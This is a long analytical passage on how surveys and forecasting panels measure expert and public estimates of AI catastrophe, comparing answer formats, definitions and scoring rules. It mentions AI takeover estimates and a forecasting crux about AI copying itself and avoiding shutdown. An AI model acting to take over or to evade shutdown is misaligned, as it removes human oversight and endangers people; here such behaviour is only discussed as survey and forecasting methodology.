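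Bensinger's scheme also separates how good an outcome would be from what people will manage to do. Soares's estimates depend almost entirely on whether anyone solves the problem of giving superintelligence the right aims. His answer to the five-option question would therefore be little more than his probability that somebody solves it, and a researcher who gave a different probability for "extremely bad" might disagree with him only about that technical problem. Some readers objected that the conditions settle the answers, because success is good by definition in one scenario and failure is bad by definition in another. This is partly true, but the objection doesn't apply to the estimates for a world without superintelligence.

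### Takeover, death and a ruined future

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, divided bad outcomes from AI by what happens rather than by how good the result is. He gave separate probabilities because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome" without making clear which outcome they meant. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete, which is close to HLMI.

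| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| – by AI systems that other AI systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
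| – through a takeover | 22% |
| – through extinction without a takeover | 9% |
| – in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

The rows overlap, so they can't all be added. Of the 46% for a ruined future, 26 points are for futures in which most people are still alive after ten years. Christiano describes a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. He says this need not be a terrible future, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average.

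If he had answered the five-option question, he could have defended almost any number up to 46% for "extremely bad". If he took the category to mean literal extinction, his answer would be below 20%, because "most humans die" also covers disasters with survivors. If he also counted every takeover and every permanent dystopia, it would be 46%. His answer could more than double without any change in his beliefs, which is a bigger difference than most of those between the years of AI Impacts' survey.

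Single numbers for well-known people also hide which outcome each person meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10–20% for Christiano and more than 90% for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A month later, Christiano published separate figures, including 15% for a takeover by human-built systems, 20% for mass death and 46% for a ruined future. The first two fit his earlier range, but the third does not. Readers who compare him with Yudkowsky can't tell how much of the gap comes from different beliefs and how much from the event each man had in mind.

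Christiano's figures also take into account the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50%, up from 15%. Someone who discussed the figures with him put the chance of things going badly at 95% or more unless society changed radically. AI Impacts doesn't tell respondents whether to assume a strong response to the risk, a weak one or none. Two researchers could therefore both answer 15%, one because they think the problem is easy and the other because they think it is hard but expect governments to act in time.

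### Differences between good futures

In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) looks at the other end of the scale and considers how good the future will be if humanity survives. He argues that eutopia, a future close to the best possible, is fragile and easy to miss, partly because the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum.

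Suppose the value of a future depends on five things, such as how fairly it shares resources and how it treats animals, and each gets a mark from 0 to 1. A future that gets 0.7 for each is worth 0.7 if the marks are averaged, but about 0.17 (0.7⁵) if they are multiplied. Multiplying also means that a single 0 makes a future worthless. People in the future worth 0.17 might be happier than anyone alive today, even though it achieves about a sixth of the possible value.

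This argument matters for the survey because "extremely good" would include both a future worth 17% of the best possible and one worth 100%. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are worth 20% of the best on average. The expected value is then 19%. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 20%, while doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 38%. With numbers like these, the most important differences are between futures that a respondent could put in the same category.

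Whether numbers like these are realistic depends on a person's moral views. MacAskill asks which views are "fussy", meaning that they count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. He distinguishes views that put an upper limit on value from those that don't. If there is no limit and every extra happy life adds as much as the first, a future in which people stay on Earth forever loses almost all possible value. If there is a limit and a rich, peaceful civilisation on one planet comes close to it, staying on Earth loses very little, and the five-option question misses much less.

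Astral Codex Ten lists MacAskill with a risk of just 3%. A survey that recorded only that number would place him among the optimists, near people who think the future will go well without further effort once extinction is avoided, but he argues almost the opposite in his essays.

### The case for coarse categories

A more detailed list would help only if respondents could use it. To choose between Bensinger's categories, respondents have to estimate what fraction of the future's potential value a civilisation achieves and judge whether its inhabitants are conscious. Most AI researchers have never had a reason to think about either. One reader stopped filling in the seven probabilities because it wasn't clear what "value" meant. Another told this reader to use their own idea of a good outcome, which brings back the disagreement the definitions were supposed to remove.

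Even people who have spent years on these subjects don't trust their own estimates much. Soares described his as rough, unstable and off the cuff. Christiano asked readers to treat his as having half a significant figure, and wrote that his answer might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If an expert's answer to one question can change by a factor of two overnight, splitting that question into seven may produce answers that mostly reflect the day they were given. Someone who replied to Christiano assigned 33% to outcomes that wouldn't fit any of the available categories.

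Broad labels also let respondents apply their own values. If a government wants to know how many AI researchers expect to be pleased with the results of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), "on balance good" is a reasonable category, even if the researchers would be pleased for different reasons. Using a longer list of specific outcomes would also change the answers, since people tend to assign some probability to every category.

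The case for broad labels is weaker for bad outcomes than for good ones. People with different moral views agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what the best future would be, and respondents can tell extinction, AI takeover and permanent dictatorship apart without a theory of value. This is why Christiano's table works. Designers who split the bad category would still need to keep events separate from value judgements. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI risk at a large philanthropic funder, listed four possible outcomes: utopia, dystopia, middling worlds and "paperclipping", which means a world run by AI with the wrong aims. A reader pointed out that the first three describe how good the world is and the fourth describes how it came about, so a paperclipping world could also be a middling one. The label "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" has a milder form of the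 same problem, because it uses an event to illustrate a value judgement.

AI Impacts could keep the five options and still find out what respondents include in them. After the existing question, it could describe a few futures in a sentence each, such as a comfortable life under permanent AI rule or a worldwide dictatorship that never ends, and ask respondents to tick a category for each. This would take about a minute and wouldn't require another probability estimate. Because the new question would come afterwards, it couldn't affect the answers that AI Impacts compares from year to year.

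## Polls that use other answer formats

Most polls about AI ask people to pick one answer, rate a risk in words, agree or disagree with a statement, or write down what worries them most, rather than divide 100% among several futures. Pollsters also report these results as percentages, but they are shares of respondents, not probabilities like AI Impacts' figures.

### Ticking one option

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe polled 2,000 American adults through the firm YouGov. Each person could choose only one of nearly the same five options, or "I don't know". Their *High-level machine intelligence*, published by GovAI, defines HLMI as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts sets.

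AI Impacts lists the full results: 5% for "extremely good", 21% for "on balance good", 21% for neutral, 22% for "on balance bad", 12% for "extremely bad" and 18% for "I don't know". More Americans expected harm than benefit, by 34% to 26%.

The 12% is the share of people who chose the worst option, which can be very different from the average probability people give that option. The table compares three invented groups of 100 people in which each person ticks the option they think most likely.

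| Group | Share ticking "extremely bad" | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people are certain of it and 88 are certain of a good outcome | 12% | 12% |
| Everyone gives it 12% and thinks another option more likely | 0% | 12% |
| Everyone gives it 30% and no other option more than 25% | 100% | 30% |

The real poll leaves the mean probability of "extremely bad" almost unknown. Of the people who ticked one of the five options, 15% chose "extremely bad". The most likely of five options must have a probability of at least 20%, so these people gave "extremely bad" between 20% and 100%. The other 85% could have given it anything from 0% to just under 50%. The mean could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 57%.

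The "I don't know" answers also complicate the comparison with researchers, because AI Impacts' five boxes don't include that option. A person without a view might put 20% in each box. If all 18% who answered "I don't know" had done so, they would have added 3.6 points to the mean of every category, including the worst.

GovAI reports that in 2016 researchers gave a mean probability of 27% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad". The 9% is below the ceiling of about 13% estimated earlier from the published scores. It also equals the 2023 mean, so the 14% in 2022 looks like the exception.

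Zhang and Dafoe compared the two groups by scoring answers from 2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad". The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08. But Zhang and her colleagues later reported 0.52 for the same 2016 researchers, and the category means support that figure. The two extreme categories alone add 0.36 to the researchers' score. For the total to be 0.08, the mean for "on balance bad" would have to be 28 points higher than the mean for "on balance good", but the medians were 10% and 25% respectively. The 0.08 is probably a mistake, which would make the real gap between the public and the researchers about 0.7.

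Some of that gap could still come from the format. Someone who gives 40% to "extremely bad" and 30% to each of the good options scores 0.1, close to neutral. If they instead tick the most likely option, they count as −2.

### The same question for experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 56% of AI experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the following two decades would be very or somewhat positive, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Both groups answered on the same scale, so the answer format is unlikely to explain these differences. The public's figures come from a survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024.

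This is good evidence that experts are more hopeful than the public, but much weaker evidence about extinction. An expert who sees a 10% chance of human extinction can still expect a somewhat positive impact, and Pew asked about one country over 20 years without assuming that HLMI will exist. For the same reasons, the 56% can't be compared with the 68% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents who thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones.

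An older Pew poll had only two options. Fortune (2018) reports that Pew asked 979 researchers, developers, business leaders and activists whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030, and that 63% were hopeful and 37% were not. The article begins by describing the 37% as concerned that humanity will be worse off, but the poll had no separate option for people who expected little change.

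*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares responses from 4,260 researchers around the world with earlier polls of the British public. Among the researchers, 9% thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the public. Both groups picked the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups seem to disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms.

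A single question about the balance of risks and benefits also fails to identify people who expect a lot of both. O’Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and two co-authors measured perceived risks and benefits separately among 2,352 AI scientists. Bao's team classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Similarly, AI Impacts found that about a third of its respondents were optimists who also saw a serious chance of disaster.

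### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London also asked the researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The question drew 3,718 written answers, which the team sorted under 51 codes, with up to three codes for each answer.

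| Code | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3.4% a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. But the figure depends heavily on how they defined the codes. They coded an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as "disempowerment", although AI Impacts' direct question covers that outcome. Adding the codes for existential risk, alignment and disempowerment gives at most 8.4%, since one answer could have several codes. Including "advanced AI" and "safety" raises the maximum to 12%.

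Splitting the answers into so many codes makes every share small. The average code applied to 2.7% of answers, so existential risk, at 3%, was slightly more common than average. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group wrote about alignment or control. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam still concludes that these fears are a small part of the picture.

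The low figure is consistent with AI Impacts' results, as Portfolio.hu also points out. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may worry most about misinformation, which they can already see happening. Even if every respondent had ranked extinction second, nobody would have named it.

AI Impacts found a similar order when it asked about concern. Portfolio.hu reports that in the 2024 wave, 83% of researchers considered AI-made false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Most of that 46% would name something else if asked an open question about their one main worry.

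The HLMI condition may also explain part of the difference, because the London team set no such condition, so its respondents could think about the AI they knew. Among researchers who agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not agree.

O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the open answers that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the team didn't define the term. They argue more convincingly that AI Impacts' method, which asks researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, treats them as having special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The five-option question records each person's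 uncertainty, but respondents can't use it to explain that they are more worried about something else.

### Risk in words

In many polls, people describe a risk as "moderate" or "significant" instead of giving it a number. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. 48.6% rated AI as very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% rated it that way for the average American. The same people used the same scale both times, so the 14-point gap came from a small change in what they were judging.

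In September 2026, the news site Politico commissioned a poll about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 American adults polled thought this was "almost certain" to happen, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

If the 17% who answered "almost certain" meant a probability of 90% or more, their answers alone would put the public's mean estimate above 15%, close to the researchers' mean of 18.3% in AI Impacts' 2024 wave. Nobody can calculate the full mean, because "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Although 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, only 48% favoured a pause in AI development, so at least 15% saw such a risk without favouring a pause.

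The same poll ran in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian-language report on the results, puts the average share who thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed at 12% across the six countries, so the average outside the United States must have been about 11%. Because the question was the same in every country, Americans seem more likely than people in the other five to choose the most extreme answer.

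Americans' views are harder to compare over time because the wording and the list of answers changed. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 poll, 12% chose "extremely bad", while in 2026, 37% called the risk of destruction significant or almost certain. People have probably become more worried after eight years of progress and warnings from AI companies, but no poll has used both versions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the changed question.

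### Agreeing with a statement

In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. Several pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with the statement, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares three of the results.

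| Group | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI risk, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |

Because the statement stayed the same, most of these differences must come from the people or the dates. The undergraduates were less than half as likely to agree as people who came to a talk at the same university, and far less likely than ordinary voters, which shows how hard it is to predict a group's opinion.

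Whether people agree that preventing extinction is a priority is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree, since governments also prepare for unlikely pandemics. Someone who puts it at 50% could disagree because they consider the risk far more important than pandemics.

### One group, several formats

The clearest evidence about formats comes from a poll that asked the same people several kinds of question. The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The results below come from two articles about the poll, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian) and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (in French).

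| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's long-run impact on humanity | Very or fairly good | 48.5% |
| | Somewhat negative | 19.4% |
| | Extremely negative | 9.7% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century | At least 10% | More than 40% |
| Will self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | Very plausible | 30.4% |
| | Somewhat plausible | 33.3% |
| Biggest danger of the next ten years | Misuse by people | 37.9% |
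| | Effects on society, such as concentrated power | 28.2% |
| | AI systems with the wrong goals | 20.4% |

A journalist could use this poll to report that 10%, 20%, 40% or 64% of AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, depending on the question. The same people were asked all the questions, which differ in format and in the periods and events they cover. Only ten respondents chose "extremely negative", while more than 40 gave a catastrophe a chance of at least 10%. Since 29.1% chose either of the negative answers, at least a tenth of the sample gave a catastrophe that much chance but didn't expect a negative impact overall.

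In the Cybernews poll, 20.4% of respondents chose AI systems with the wrong goals as the biggest danger. In the London team's open answers, existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together accounted for at most 8.4%. Cybernews listed the danger as an option, which could explain the gap, because people give more weight to causes that appear on a list, as the car mechanics in Fischhoff's experiment did. But the London team collected its answers two years earlier from a different sample, so events in between and differences in recruitment could also explain it.

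### Three small samples in 2026

In 2026, three other groups answered questions much like AI Impacts' extinction-or-disempowerment question, with very different results. The table compares their results with those from AI Impacts' latest wave.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Any percentage | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
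| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | A percentage | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk | As for the researchers, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | One of seven ranges | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Advanced AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control | 2050 | A percentage, or no estimate | Three answers of 60–80%, others low |

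The safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, and the 59 are those who let the organisers publish their answers. They gave the same kind of answer as AI Impacts' respondents, so format can't explain much of the difference. The 2100 deadline probably made little difference either, since a 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points in AI Impacts' 2023 experiment. Including other causes, such as nuclear war, may have raised the numbers a little. But people who think extinction is likely are more likely to work on preventing it, and this selection is the most natural explanation for the median of 25%.

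The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, but they disagreed less than this range suggests. Their standard deviation was 24.2 points, so by the measure used earlier for AI researchers, disagreement accounts for about 26% of their total uncertainty, compared with roughly 40% for the researchers. Most of the rest comes from individual leaders' own uncertainty.

Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that it might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human values still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us were left. A single median combines answers based on these different interpretations.

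The Harvard event differed from AI Impacts' survey in its audience, wording and answer format. The talk was based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which confirms that they were unusually worried. The added assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded could also have raised their answers a lot, since Christiano puts the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at 15%, but at 50% if nobody tries to prevent it.

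The ranges may also have raised the answers. Six of the seven lie above 5%, the researchers' median in 2023, and each has a label, such as "possible but unlikely" for 20–40%. Someone who considers extinction possible but unlikely, without a number in mind, would choose that range, which centers on 30%. The published answers don't show how much of the gap between 5% and 50% comes from the audience, the assumption or the ranges.

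Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the discussion. After about an hour, the median had moved up one range, to 60–80%, which the study reports as its midpoint, 70%. But 61% of people kept the same answer, and the mean rose by only six points. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher range and none chose a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two chose a lower range and the rest kept their answers.

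The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled the Nordic group. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, while a third group declined to give a number because too little is known. Averaging the numbers would leave out the expert opinion that nobody can estimate the risk.

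## Panels that forecast measurable thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks about threshold events, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. This avoids two problems with answers like "extremely bad", which respondents have to interpret for themselves and nobody can check afterwards. The institute usually puts the same questions to experts on a subject and to superforecasters, whose past forecasts were unusually accurate.

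### Two lines in the 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 169 people took part: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written arguments that persuaded others.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Ten percent of humanity is now over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for each event from any cause by 2100.

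| By 2100, from any cause | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Expert figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Difference between the two | 14 points | 8 points | 1.8 |

Disasters that kill at least 800 million people but leave at least 5,000 alive account for about 70% of the probability that experts assign to catastrophe, and nearly 90% of the probability that superforecasters assign to it. These shares are approximate because they are calculated from medians. A survey that asked only about extinction would miss most of the risk that both groups forecast, and would make the groups look much further apart than a survey that asked only about catastrophe.

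The median forecast for extinction caused by AI was about 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction through nuclear war, readers commenting under the announcement quoted figures of 0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters. The experts' forecast was therefore about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear war, close to the ratio of about eight for AI.

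People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably has little to do with AI. Differences in who joined and who stayed may also have contributed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement work on existential risk. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have taken the subject more seriously than those who left.

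Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, and nobody could ever score a correct forecast of extinction. The institute therefore asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and offered bonuses to those who did this well and wrote persuasive arguments. Participants who were better at predicting the others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is a weak reason to trust the lower numbers, because someone with ordinary views can predict a group well by assuming that everyone thinks alike, while the same assumption would mislead someone with unusual views, even correct ones.

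### Two groups that argued for eight weeks

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid them to persuade each other. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes two groups of eleven people. The "skeptical" group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The "concerned" group was made up of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

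The groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its present size, for at least a million years. The definition excludes the much larger class of disasters from which people would rebuild.

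After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% in the skeptical group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups still disagreed even though the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Members of each group could also summarise the other group's arguments well.

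The institute asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of its illustrations shows how a crux works. A concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. If it does, the forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts have to average out to the present one:

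0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

A skeptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on the answer to a different question. For at least half of the people in each group, the best question was at least as useful as these examples. The institute rates the examples at 5% to 10% of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The two groups therefore expected to disagree almost as much in 2030, whatever happened. Widely discussed questions, such as AI's near-term economic effects, explained even less of their disagreement.

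### A longer horizon and a wider list of harms

The institute also asked both groups about the next thousand years, with a wider list of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, whether intentionally, unintentionally or through human misuse; a 50% fall in the human population because of misaligned AI; and a fall in self-rated human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misaligned AI, accidents or misuse. The outcomes didn't overlap, so participants could add up the probabilities.

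| | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any outcome on the wider list within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's median was about 170 times the skeptical group's on the narrow question, but only a third higher on the wide one. Nearly all of the change came from the skeptical group, whose median rose 250-fold while the concerned group's doubled. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours of an interview with the institute's Ezra Karger, leads with this finding.

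The institute changed both the deadline and the list of harms, so the two totals alone can't show which change mattered more. The last row of the table suggests that the deadline mattered a great deal. Both groups expected AI to surpass people in nearly every field by 2100, but the median skeptic expected humans to remain the main force until about 2450. Skeptics who think AI won't be able to do terrible harm until then will assign almost no probability to such harm by 2100, but a high probability to it over the next thousand years.

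If the skeptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would have fallen before 2100, nearly 20 times their figure for an existential catastrophe. Some of this difference must come from harms short of collapse or from the skeptics expecting most of the danger to come later.

The pull towards equal shares is unlikely to be the main reason the skeptics reached 30% on the longer list, because they showed almost no sign of it on the narrow question. Their median answer to that yes-or-no question was 0.12%, so by the formula used earlier, an even split can have had a weight of no more than 0.24%. Naming specific harms may, however, have reminded some skeptics of dangers they had overlooked.

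The two groups could agree on the total and still expect different outcomes. One group's total might consist mostly of extinction and the other's mostly of unhappy but surviving people. Each group had eleven people, so one or two different recruits could have moved a median by several points. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later described the collaboration in the journal *Risk Analysis*, with a subtitle that refers to the collaboration's limits.

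Many skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed more about timing and size than about whether AI is dangerous, which a reader could not tell from the 2100 forecasts alone.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

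In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it plans to run until 2028. The panel has more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, LEAP can track how their views change more directly than AI Impacts, which draws a new sample for each wave. The institute first repeated a question from the opening wave in a wave it reported in June 2026.

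The panel mostly forecasts measurable quantities, such as the share of American electricity that AI uses. The experts still disagreed on these precise questions. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the total variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. By the similar measure applied earlier to AI Impacts' extinction-or-disempowerment question, disagreement accounted for roughly 40%.

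One question in the first wave, three and a half pages long, asked about AI in general and described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle most customer complaints and half of the freelance software jobs that take people less than eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than a person and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and finds cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario falls in between. Panellists had to say which scenario would fit best, and the institute told them that real progress might be uneven across abilities.

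The list has no scenario for stagnation, so a panellist who expects almost no progress has to choose the slow one. The word "slow" makes that scenario's dishwashing robots seem like the least anyone should expect. Yarrow Bouchard, who criticised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's abilities by 2030 well below one in a thousand. Other panellists told the institute that the slow scenario had already arrived.

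Connacher Murphy, a researcher who helps run the panel, replied on the forum that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range. The objection still matters because if people can't agree on whether a scenario describes the present, the same answer can stand for very different forecasts.

### What share of the panel will choose a scenario

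The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critical post, reproduces the question, which asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A share of people is different from a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

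Bouchard first noticed the mistake, and a blogger who writes as titotal worked out what follows from it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. If it doesn't, she expects 20% of them to choose it anyway, because people judge progress differently. Her average forecast of the share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

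The panellist's best answer depends on how the institute scores it. According to titotal, LEAP uses the squared difference between forecast and result. Under this rule she does best by giving the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. That average is 36%, and her expected penalty for it is about 868. Answering 23%, the probability she believes, would raise the penalty to about 1,039. If the institute used the plain difference instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

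The published 23% could therefore reflect several quite different sets of beliefs among the experts. They may have misread the question and entered their own probabilities, as one panellist admitted on the forum that he had done. Or they may all consider rapid progress nearly impossible but expect about a fifth of their colleagues to see it anyway.

The report's footnote described yet another question, the probability that panellists would choose "rapid" as the best match. If this means the panel's most popular choice, the panellist in the example would answer 23%, her own probability of "rapid", as long as she expected the panel to choose correctly. If she thought the panel might get it wrong, her answer would again differ from her own probability.

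The institute asked for forecasts of the panel's choice because these can still be scored if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. This is resolution by panel opinion, meaning that a vote settles the question instead of a measurement. Karger also argued that this method separates a panellist's own fixed views from what well-informed people will conclude. A panellist who would call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what everybody else will say.

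titotal accepted that scoring matters but doubted that one question could separate the two. Someone who answers 50% may expect a reliable panel and be unsure about AI, or may expect the panel to vote at random. titotal proposed asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, and then for the share of the panel they expect to agree if that scenario happens. This would add some work for respondents, but the answers would show what they believe and also allow the institute to score them.

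The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger thought the effect on the report's main findings was small because each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that this was fair. Respondents' intended meaning is still unknown, so the panel's average for this question remains hard to interpret.

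### Technologies of the century and the millennium

In another LEAP question, respondents compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. A "technology of the year" is comparable to the video recorder, a "technology of the century" to electricity or the car, and a "technology of the millennium" to the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

The median expert expected AI to be a technology of the century. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that it would be at least that important, a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium, and a 15% chance that it would be no more important than a technology of the year. The public gave a lower chance, 43%, that it would be at least a technology of the century.

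This scale measures how much AI changes the world, not whether the change is good or bad. An AI that cured most diseases and one that killed a billion people would both rank at least as high as the Industrial Revolution. A researcher could give a high answer here and any answer to the five-option question, so the 32% can't be read as a measure of hope or fear.

### Forecasts of AI harm in 2026

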